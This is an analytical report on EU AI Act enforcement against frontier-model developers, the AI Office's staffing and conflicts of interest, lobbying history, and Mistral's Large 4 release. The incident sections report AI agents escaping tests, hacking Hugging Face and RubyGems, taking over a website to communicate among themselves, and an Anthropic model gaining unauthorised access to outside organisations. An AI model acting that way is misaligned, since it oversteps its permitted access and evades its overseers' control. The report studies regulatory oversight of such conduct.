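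*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories when the Commission first published it in August 2025. That is a large gap for Europeans who see downloadable Chinese models as their fallback, although the act binds non-signatories too.

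METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has written an example of the safety framework that each developer is expected to produce under the Code. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as the policy of an imaginary developer. METR warns that it may not follow the Code in every respect, but it gives a good idea of what compliance might involve. The developer sorts each risk into tiers and decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches one. In the example, a model reaches the cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must be able to keep most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities, monitor use and ban criminals.

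The Code leaves real developers to choose their own tiers, as METR did, so a company can set a threshold that its next model will not reach. The AI Office can object, but it would have to show that the threshold is in the wrong place, and there is little agreement among experts on where it should be.

Under the Code, a developer also need not protect a model from theft if a more capable open-weight model is already available for download. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is freely available. But this means that each powerful open release lowers the security the Code requires of other developers. METR's imaginary developer would never publish the weights of a model that could guide a novice towards a biological weapon. The act does not ban such a release. It requires the provider to reduce the risk, and leaves the provider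 to explain how it can do that for a model it no longer controls.

### Incidents that companies report, and those they don't

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and describe their response. The act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, a breach of fundamental rights, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control but causes none of these harms, the escape does not clearly qualify, though a safety regulator would learn more from it than from many accidents.

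OpenAI's conduct in 2026 showed how much room for interpretation this leaves. In July its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and OpenAI notified the AI Office. It did not report two other cases. In one, its agents had taken over a German-language website and used it as a forum to talk to one another. In the other, outside security researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* concludes that the company may be reading the duty rather narrowly.

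That reading may be lawful. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may fall outside the act. The Code is more specific and calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI has signed the Code, but it is voluntary and does not specify how serious an unsuccessful attack has to be before it should be reported.

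Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). His complaint is hard to reconcile fully with OpenAI's notification, which may have come before or after the post. If it came before, the Commission knew about the breach and did not disclose it, which points to a lack of openness in Brussels. If it came after, Benifei was right. In either case, the AI Office relied on a company to notice the problem, judge it serious and disclose it.

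According to the European Commission, the AI Office has since also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another channel for firms that build on a provider's model and suspect the provider of breaking the rules. These channels matter because the RubyGems case came to light only through outsiders.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission now has powers that it can use in sequence. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through the model's interface or to its source code. It may do this when a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or in the worst case to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers to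 fix a problem, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Article 101 backs this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same maximum for providers that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one. A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August, sets out how providers must give access to a model and how they can defend themselves before they are fined, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

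According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers and so probably saw some of the letters. Some accounts give 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by the 26th. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the Commission was already in close contact with some developers of the most advanced models, so it sent questions about safety only to the others. She asked them how they would stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with the advice they received, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received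 questions about copyright.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that it could recall a model. It had not previously raised that possibility in connection with actual incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, held a special meeting on models that had escaped control. Meanwhile, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

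In November the Commission went back to both companies and asked how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. This question is especially relevant because Article 55 depends on a provider being able to see what its model is doing.

The only enforcement steps known by late November were requests for information. The open letter to EU leaders called for the Commission to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Four months of information requests is not slow by the Commission's standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months of starting enforcement but fined nobody in the first year. The worry is that frontier models change faster than social networks,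 so a year-long evaluation will probably describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

The two companies may also have a legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the act does not cover testing.

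The Commission can argue, though not conclusively, that the AI Act covers a developer's internal experiments. Article 55 expressly covers risks from development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a provider's purely internal use of its own model can be exempt from the rules only if the model poses no systemic risk. But that passage is about models in working systems, so it arguably doesn't cover experiments. The Commission's case is strongest when the tested model is also on sale, which may help it against OpenAI, since one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was Sol, then the company's flagship. The case is weakest for an unreleased model, which may well be the most dangerous one a company has.

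### Thirty-six people and their helpers

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, but most do not examine frontier models. Reported figures for the size of its AI safety unit vary. In June Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36, and two days later a Commission official told Soares it was 38. Another 34 people work on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

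About forty people could examine a handful of developers reasonably well if they did little else. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Its staff will struggle to do that while also pursuing dozens of companies over copyright and answering complaints about chatbots. According to Christoph, Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

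The AI Office has had problems with recruitment as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in March that the office was having trouble filling posts, though it had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. The office has since found a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems.

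The British institute could be the most useful source of outside help. It has tested frontier models for years, including Fable 5, but it depends on developers' consent. The AI Office can compel access but has yet to show that it can use that access well, so the two have an obvious interest in working together. The EU and Britain both belong to an international network of government testers that is developing common methods for evaluating models. These would save the AI Office time but would not entitle it to British results, which may be covered by a promise of secrecy to the developer. The Commission could instead appoint outside experts for its own evaluation, and British testers would be natural candidates if the rules on expertise and independence allow it.

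ENISA offers limited help in assessing whether Mythos 5 will obey its developer, because Anthropic gave the agency the model only for defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities in European software.

### Developers in Europe and abroad

The AI Office's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office therefore has the same legal powers over a developer in Paris, San Francisco or Hangzhou, though in practice it has more leverage over the one in Paris.

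The difference lies partly in how easily the Commission can collect fines. It can collect them easily from Mistral, and to a large extent from Google and OpenAI, which have European subsidiaries and many European customers. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away may have no assets in Europe to seize. Foreign providers must appoint an EU representative if their model poses systemic risk, but the representative can only relay the AI Office's requests.

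Juijn, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, warned that a foreign company can also leave the EU market. Leaving would be expensive for Google, but Mistral would find it much harder to give up its home market, where its main selling point is that it is European.

Foreign governments can also obstruct enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. Officials who expect a fine to bring tariffs may send another letter instead. The order of 12 June suggests a more direct obstacle, because it applied to all foreigners, including the Commission's evaluators. If the AI Office had already held its Article 92 powers that month, it could have demanded access that American law forbade Anthropic to give. No government outside the EU could block access to a Mistral model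 in this way unless Mistral depended on foreign machines to run it.

This is a good argument that having European developers would improve oversight, but it has two weaknesses. European models trail the American ones, so the AI Office has the most power over the models least likely to cause a catastrophe. The office would also be policing companies it is supposed to promote, which might make it more lenient with them than with Google.

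Being based in Europe does not make a developer's inner workings visible to regulators. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act gives the Commission no right to search a provider's offices. The AI Office must rely on the documents and access it requests, whether the company is in Paris or San Francisco.

### When the weights are already public

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for the AI Office to inspect the model, because the provider cannot fit a downloaded copy with a stricter filter for inspectors than for customers. The office can still use Article 91 of the AI Act to ask how the provider trained the model and what the provider's own tests found.

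Once people have downloaded a model, a recall achieves very little because their copies stay in circulation. The Commission can order the provider to take down its official download page, warn users and stop supporting the model. It can also fine the provider for inadequate precautions, which may make it more careful with its next release.

Someone who obtains a copy of a model does not take over the provider's duties. A host that runs an unmodified model for others is not its provider, and someone who removes the model's refusals probably isn't either. Under the act's rules for AI systems, national authorities can act against a company that builds an unlawful product on the model, but many of them were not ready. According to a briefing by the Parliament's researchers, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March who their single point of contact for this work would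 be.

A foreign developer can avoid the act by stating clearly in its licence that nobody may use the model in the EU. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, under the Commission's guidelines that company counts as the model's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. This gives the authorities somebody within reach to hold responsible, but a start-up that had no part in the training could hardly produce the documents that Article 53 requires.

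The AI Office can effectively stop an open-weight model only before its release, when its powers are most open to challenge. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can expire during training, so the office may know months ahead that a systemic-risk model is coming. It could use that time to ask how the developer intends to control a model that anyone will be able to alter. The developer could refuse to answer, arguing that the act does not yet apply because the model is still in development.

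## How the wish for European models presses on the safety rules

The AI Office both regulates and promotes European developers, which gives them good reason to ask it for lenient treatment. The fear is that a government will count on a domestic developer to succeed, the developer will warn that rules will make it lose the race, and the government will weaken the rules or fail to enforce them. Something close to this happened in late 2023, when France and Germany adopted two young companies' arguments against binding rules for AI models. Since then, similar pressure has delayed other parts of the AI Act, but the duties for frontier models have stayed on schedule.

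### The dispute over foundation models

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models, which the act now calls general-purpose models. Mistral was two months old. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected that a model is only a tool. At a conference that October, he compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware or ordinary software, and said that safety was the job of those who build applications (Sifted, *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023). In November he wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

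The comparison with a programming language works for many ordinary harms. If a bank uses a model to turn down loan applicants unfairly, the bank knows about that use and the model's developer doesn't. The comparison works badly for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A capable model can give a novice expertise that a programming language can't. A criminal can also download the model and run it in an application that no authority has approved or could inspect.

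Aleph Alpha, a German developer, made the same case in Berlin. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the company met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. On 9 November, several member states opposed any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, 2023).

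Nine days later France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. It called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and placed the risk in the applications of AI rather than the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. There would be no penalties at first. This was close to Mensch's position. Verfassungsblog (2023) dismissed the proposal as a declaration of lofty principles that nobody outside the companies would check. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, replied that even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency and cybersecurity, which the Parliament was asking for (Meyer 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

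The three governments lost on their main point when negotiators agreed in December, after 36 hours of talks, on binding duties, which the Commission can now enforce with fines. But they gained a good deal on scope. The Parliament had wanted obligations such as fundamental-rights checks for foundation models in general, whereas the final act reserves its safety duties for the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded the compute threshold. If so, the compromise imposed the safety duties on one American company and no European one. Mensch told Le Monde that the final act was "perfectly manageable for us".

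It is harder to establish how much of this was Mistral's doing. The company had remarkable access for its size. It had 22 employees when it met the head of the Commission's digital department, a little over two months after its founding, and its representatives dined with President Macron. Cédric O, a co-founder who led its lobbying, had been Macron's digital minister until 2022. As minister, he had said that "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's "technological sovereignty". Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, wrote after the dinner that he had said something one week and seen the head of state act on it the next. His post, as Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it, does not mention the AI Act.

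Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha was decisive. The timing fits, and the joint paper repeats their argument, but neither proves that the governments would have accepted the Parliament's text without that lobbying. TIME reported at the time that large American companies were lobbying for the same result, and Corporate Europe Observatory itself had described this four months earlier in *Byte by byte* (2023). Mistral's most likely contribution was to give France a national reason for a position that American companies could not have persuaded it to take as easily.

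The sovereignty argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral and the two companies agreed that Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. They had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. An investment that small is weak evidence that it had. But the self-regulation that France sought for Mistral's benefit would also have freed OpenAI and Google from binding rules.

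### The pause Brussels refused and the delay it granted

By March 2025, Mensch had softened his position. He thought the AI Act premature and too focused on technology, but Bertuzzi (2025) reports that he called regulation "in a workable state" and said it was not Europe's biggest problem. Four months later, Mistral signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years.

By early July, the heads of 46 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, had signed the letter asking the EU to delay its AI rules, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They said that complex rules put at risk "the development of European champions", and they wanted the delay to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. They had one fair complaint, that the duties for general-purpose models would begin within a month although the Code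 of Practice had not yet appeared. Two American companies, Alphabet and Meta, also pressed for a delay, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*.

The Commission refused to pause the rules, although several member states had also asked it to. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 4 July, as Reuters reported in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). The model duties took effect on 2 August as planned, and Mistral, which had complained about the rules, signed the Code.

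In September a Commission official assured members of the Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). The word "overall" left room for a partial one. In November, the month of the Berlin summit, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act. It became law in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, and set a new timetable.

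| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models, including safety duties for systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
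| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the high-risk rules on the stated grounds that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities needed to apply the rules. That was true, as the count of only eight member states with a named contact point by March 2026 suggests. Companies would have had to prove that they met unfinished requirements. But the institutions and governments that cited the missing standards and authorities were also responsible for them.

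Lobbying probably played some part. In 2026 Mistral, Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed a standing group, the European Tech Creators, with regular access to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* notes that the group met her in late April, within a week of the institutions' first moves towards a deal on the Omnibus. The timing is weaker evidence of lobbying's influence than it seems, because the Commission had proposed the delay five months earlier and Germany was independently pushing for lighter rules. The Omnibus also extended some relief for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees, which helps growing European developers more than it helps Google.

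For frontier models, the Omnibus did not change the safety duties and slightly strengthened the AI Office. It gave the Office sole responsibility for most AI products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also gave the Office the powers of a national market authority, including on-site inspections. Those inspections concern the product, so the Office still cannot search a company's premises to investigate the model. The lawmakers also dropped the Commission's power to give a code of practice legal force across the EU through a formal act of approval. They reasoned that codes have limited legal effect, and providers can still rely on any code that the Commission and the member states assess as adequate.

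The Omnibus made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban also covers systems whose providers failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse. Lawmakers added that what a provider must do after someone gets round the precautions depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source.

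Accountability for harm has weakened more than oversight of dangerous models. The high-risk rules will not protect someone whom an AI system wrongly screens out of a job in 2026, even if the system runs on a frontier model whose developer meets every duty. The Commission had also shelved a directive on AI liability meant to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Csernatoni lists that decision among the signs of a deregulatory turn in early 2025. Her doubts about the economic benefits have some support. In 15 interviews and a workshop that Hacker, Kilian and Costas held, people from business, universities and civic groups did not regard the act itself as the main obstacle.

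### One office, two jobs

The AI Office, which asks developers how they stop people from stealing their models, also runs the European Frontier AI Initiative. The Commission announced the Initiative in October 2025 and launched it at the Berlin summit to promote competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI. The Office set up an Expert Forum to advise it. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* invited experts, particularly senior people from European AI developers, investors and industry. The forum met online for an afternoon in April 2026 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it.

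The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts and says that they are not the Commission's official position. The AI Office published the findings on 15 July, a week after the Omnibus was signed and less than three weeks before the Office gained its enforcement powers. The experts thought the next one to two years could decide whether Europe reaches a position of strength. They considered models behind the frontier an imperfect substitute for the best ones, which counts against Caffarra's hope that downloadable models are nearly good enough.

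The experts thought private investors drive frontier AI, so they wanted the EU to remove obstacles to building frontier models in Europe before spending public money. The first obstacle was the shortage of computing power and of electricity to run it, followed by the lack of growth capital, skilled people and legal certainty about using copyrighted and personal data for training. Some also wanted the EU to back a few risky projects, including alternatives to today's methods.

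On access to foreign models, they advised the EU to identify, protect and use its leverage, and to cooperate with trusted countries in the same position. They counted the size of the European market and the strength of its regulation among the EU's assets. They also asked for ambitious targets for 2030. The Office has promised to rank the recommendations and help carry them out.

The published summary contains no request for weaker safety rules. People who want to build frontier models in Europe put electricity and chips first. The conflict of interest is clearest over copyright. The Office enforces the act's copyright duties, and it has committed to acting on advice to settle the law on training data. That advice came partly from the companies that owe those duties. "Legal certainty" could mean clear permission or a clear prohibition, but a developer presumably hopes for permission. The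 advice did not deter the Office from sending out its copyright questions about six weeks after the report.

If the Initiative succeeds, the Office would also have to judge the risks of models it had helped to create. Ruling that one was too dangerous to release would mean ruling against its own project. The US Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics believed that promotion had weakened regulation.

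The Commission's independent Scientific Panel is a partial counterweight, but it cannot make the Office act. Moving the Initiative to another part of the Commission would be a cleaner solution, though it would not remove the political pressure, since the same commissioners would still want both jobs done.

### What a regulator can learn from a home industry

There is a reasonable case for keeping promotion and supervision close together. Safety testing involves many judgements that outsiders rarely see. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices. An official who has spent time with people training a large model would know better where to look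 for them.

A frontier developer based in Europe could make it easier for the EU to oversee frontier AI. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, and the AI Office has asked experts how "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models might work. A company in Paris could host such a team without the US government's permission, and what the team learned there would help it question a company in San Francisco.

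But officials who learn about frontier AI from a single company may also adopt its idea of what is normal. Governments can also gain expertise without a domestic developer. Britain's AI Security Institute learned a great deal by testing American models, and the Centre for Future Generations recommends that European governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay. Hiring experts would cost much less than building a frontier developer, and they would have no obligations to one.

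### Pressure from Washington

Dependence on foreign suppliers can also make a regulator timid. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Europeans to ease their technology rules. By May, Csernatoni had described enforcement of the Digital Services Act as in limbo and asked whether the EU was adjusting sensibly or giving in to the United States. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that two campaign groups found that companies, most of them American, had lobbied to weaken the Code of Practice.

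The record does not show that American threats changed the rules for frontier models. Five months after Vance's speech, the Commission kept the rules' starting date, and in 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and fined Google under another law despite the risk of retaliation. There is a better argument that dependence on American models could affect future enforcement. Recalling a leading American model would hurt European customers who had no replacement, and the Commission would know that when deciding whether to order a recall. It could do so more easily if those customers had a good European model to switch to.

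A European model would not, however, protect the Commission from every kind of pressure. Washington could still threaten tariffs on cars or withhold intelligence from Ukraine. At present, leniency towards American developers would also be more dangerous than leniency towards Mistral, because the Americans make the most capable models. The harm from favouring Mistral would grow as its models improved.

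The model rules have therefore survived, but they have not yet faced a hard test. They have placed little burden on European developers, because the strictest duties fell mainly on foreign companies. The political mood has also helped, though restraint is easier to ask for when foreign companies would have to exercise most of it. In September 2026 von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), and the Commission joined 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

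### What favouritism would look like

Strong evidence of favouritism would be a pair of similar cases with different outcomes. For example, the Office might accept a vague safety framework from a European developer after rejecting an equally vague one from an American company, or fine the American company for reporting an incident late but not the European one. Internal messages showing that officials responsible for promoting European AI had intervened in an investigation would be stronger evidence. A change in the compute threshold that exempted a European model would be too, although the Commission is allowed to raise the threshold as technology advances and could always find a technical reason for doing so.

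The first four months of enforcement contain no such pair, but the Office had only asked for information by then. It put its hardest known questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the choice of targets doesn't suggest bias against American companies. The choice also doesn't show that the Office would treat Mistral the same way after a comparable incident.

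Lawmaking offers better evidence, although it shows privileged access more clearly than favourable decisions. Mistral had that access in 2023, when it got much of what it wanted, and has it again through the European Tech Creators. In 2025, however, the Commission rejected its request to pause the model rules. Mistral Large 4 may be a more direct test. If its training compute exceeded the threshold and Mistral has not won an exception, the model belongs on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, and its unexplained absence would be a reason to suspect favouritism.

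## Mistral's models and its safety record

Mistral is Europe's leading AI developer, so its record is the best available guide to how a European alternative to American AI would handle safety. Independent evaluators have measured its newest model's capabilities, but almost all public information about how dangerous the model is comes from a few figures that Mistral chose to release.

### From Mistral 7B to Large 4

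Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta (Nolan, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026). Five months later, the company posted a download link for Mistral 7B, which was small enough to run on one good graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions.

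Mistral noted at the time that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. Its paper on the model included an optional safety instruction that users could add at the start of a conversation. With this instruction, the model declined all 175 harmful questions that Mistral tried.

This fitted Mensch's view that safety is the job of whoever builds the application, and Mistral held to it for years. In October 2025, its developer documentation page *Model weights* still described its open models as "not tuned for safety". Mistral had left out this tuning because it wanted users to choose their own moderation, and those who wanted a safer model could follow a tutorial. The policy was defensible for Mistral 7B, which could do little harm, but it is much harder to defend for a model that can reproduce real security flaws.

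Mistral has a reputation for openness, but the terms for its largest models have changed several times.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Not published | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Free for research; commercial users need a licence |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion, about 41 billion active | Apache 2.0 |
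| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion, 49 billion active | Free, except for companies that sell access to hosted models |

Licences for Mistral's smaller models vary too. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Willison, 2026) describes Small 4 as a single model for reasoning, images and coding. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0 in March 2026, but *Mistral Large 4* (Le Recul, 2026) lists a speech model in the same catalogue that nobody may use commercially.

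None of these is a fully open model. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, research paper or data sheet for Large 3. This weakens one of Mistral's arguments against its Chinese rivals. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, told Nolan that someone could adjust a model to leak secrets from a company's systems. Customers cannot rule this out for Mistral's models either without seeing how Mistral trained them. The better reason to trust Mistral is that European courts have jurisdiction over the company if something goes wrong.

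### The October release

On 6 October 2026 Mistral launched a preview of Large 4 that the public could use only through a moderated interface, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the planned date as 27 October. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October.

The model has a trillion parameters, some of them grouped into 128 specialised blocks called experts. For each token it uses four experts and one shared block, so only 49 billion parameters are active at a time. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that some accounts give 52 billion because they also count the layers that turn words into numbers and back. Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres.

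The preview was a useful safety measure because Mistral had all the controls of a closed model's developer until it released the weights. Mistral also gave security companies, other vetted partners and state authorities a version with less moderation and expanded hacking abilities. This was sensible because an attacker with the weights can loosen the model's restraints in much the same way.

But Mistral announced the release date before these tests had finished, and it does not appear to have published any result that would have made it withhold the weights. It also kept changing the model during testing. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer, from 28% to 41%. A partner who finished in the first week therefore tested a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral released.

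*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that during the preview, Mistral observed some misuse for cyberattacks in live traffic and was adjusting its safeguards in response. Cornelißen more cautiously reports an observation that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and adds that improving the safeguards would take months. In both accounts, Mistral published the weights before it had finished repairing the safeguards. Anyone with their own copy gets the repairs only by installing a new version, and criminals have no reason to do that.

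Large 4's licence lets anyone run, modify, retrain and redistribute the model, and build it into a commercial product. However, a company that sells access to hosted models, or has an affiliate that does, needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use. A company counts as selling access if its customers have meaningful control over what goes into the model, which makes it unclear whether products with a free-form chat box are covered. Mistral's rule applies regardless of revenue, whereas Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, asks hosting companies for a separate agreement only once their group's revenue reaches $20 million.

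Mistral probably wrote the condition to protect its income, but the condition also affects oversight. Because large hosting companies have to ask permission, Large 4 probably falls outside the AI Act's exemption for open models, and Mistral owes the AI Office documentation on it. Mistral could also use its agreements with commercial hosts to require them to monitor users and ban abusive ones. There is no sign that it does, and such terms would not affect criminals who run their own copies.

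### A strong open model, well behind the frontier

Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just ahead of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 40%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Large 4 was about to lose its lead among open models, because Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67%, by 4 November.

Large 4 ranks lower on broader tests. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis gave it 26 points on an index of general ability, while GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, both scored 32. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed models in the comparison, scored 59 and 58. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7%, narrowly the best of the open models that Mistral compared. Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

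Mistral said at the preview that Large 4 was well ahead of any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. Maier points out that this wording leaves out China, where the strongest open models come from. The result is still impressive for a company with far less computing power than its American rivals. It also means that Large 4 is the most capable model over which a European regulator has undisputed power, but not one of the most dangerous in the world.

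### What the 82% measures

Mistral reported that the preview version of Large 4 scored 82% on a security test from Artificial Analysis, the highest of any model, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero. In the test, a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. Reproducing the vulnerability means triggering it, for example with an input that makes the program crash. The patch has to remove the flaw without breaking the program.

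The two American models did badly because they refused to do the task, as Mistral itself explained. The score on such a test combines two quantities:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

A closed model that attempts one task in a hundred would score 0.9% if it succeeded at 90% of the tasks it attempted, and 0.1% if it succeeded at 10% of them. Both results would appear as roughly zero, so it is nearly impossible to tell from the score how good the model is at security research. Large 4's 82% is evidence of ability, because a model cannot pass the test without doing the work. The gap between 82% and zero mostly reflects what Anthropic and OpenAI have decided to let the public do.

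Other evidence suggests that the closed models are at least as able. Opus 5.5 scored more than twice as high as Large 4 on FrontierCode. Repairing software and exploiting it are overlapping skills, though not identical ones. Anthropic also restricted its Mythos models because they were so good at finding and exploiting flaws. A fair comparison of ability would need versions of the closed models with their refusals removed, like those the companies give to trusted defenders.

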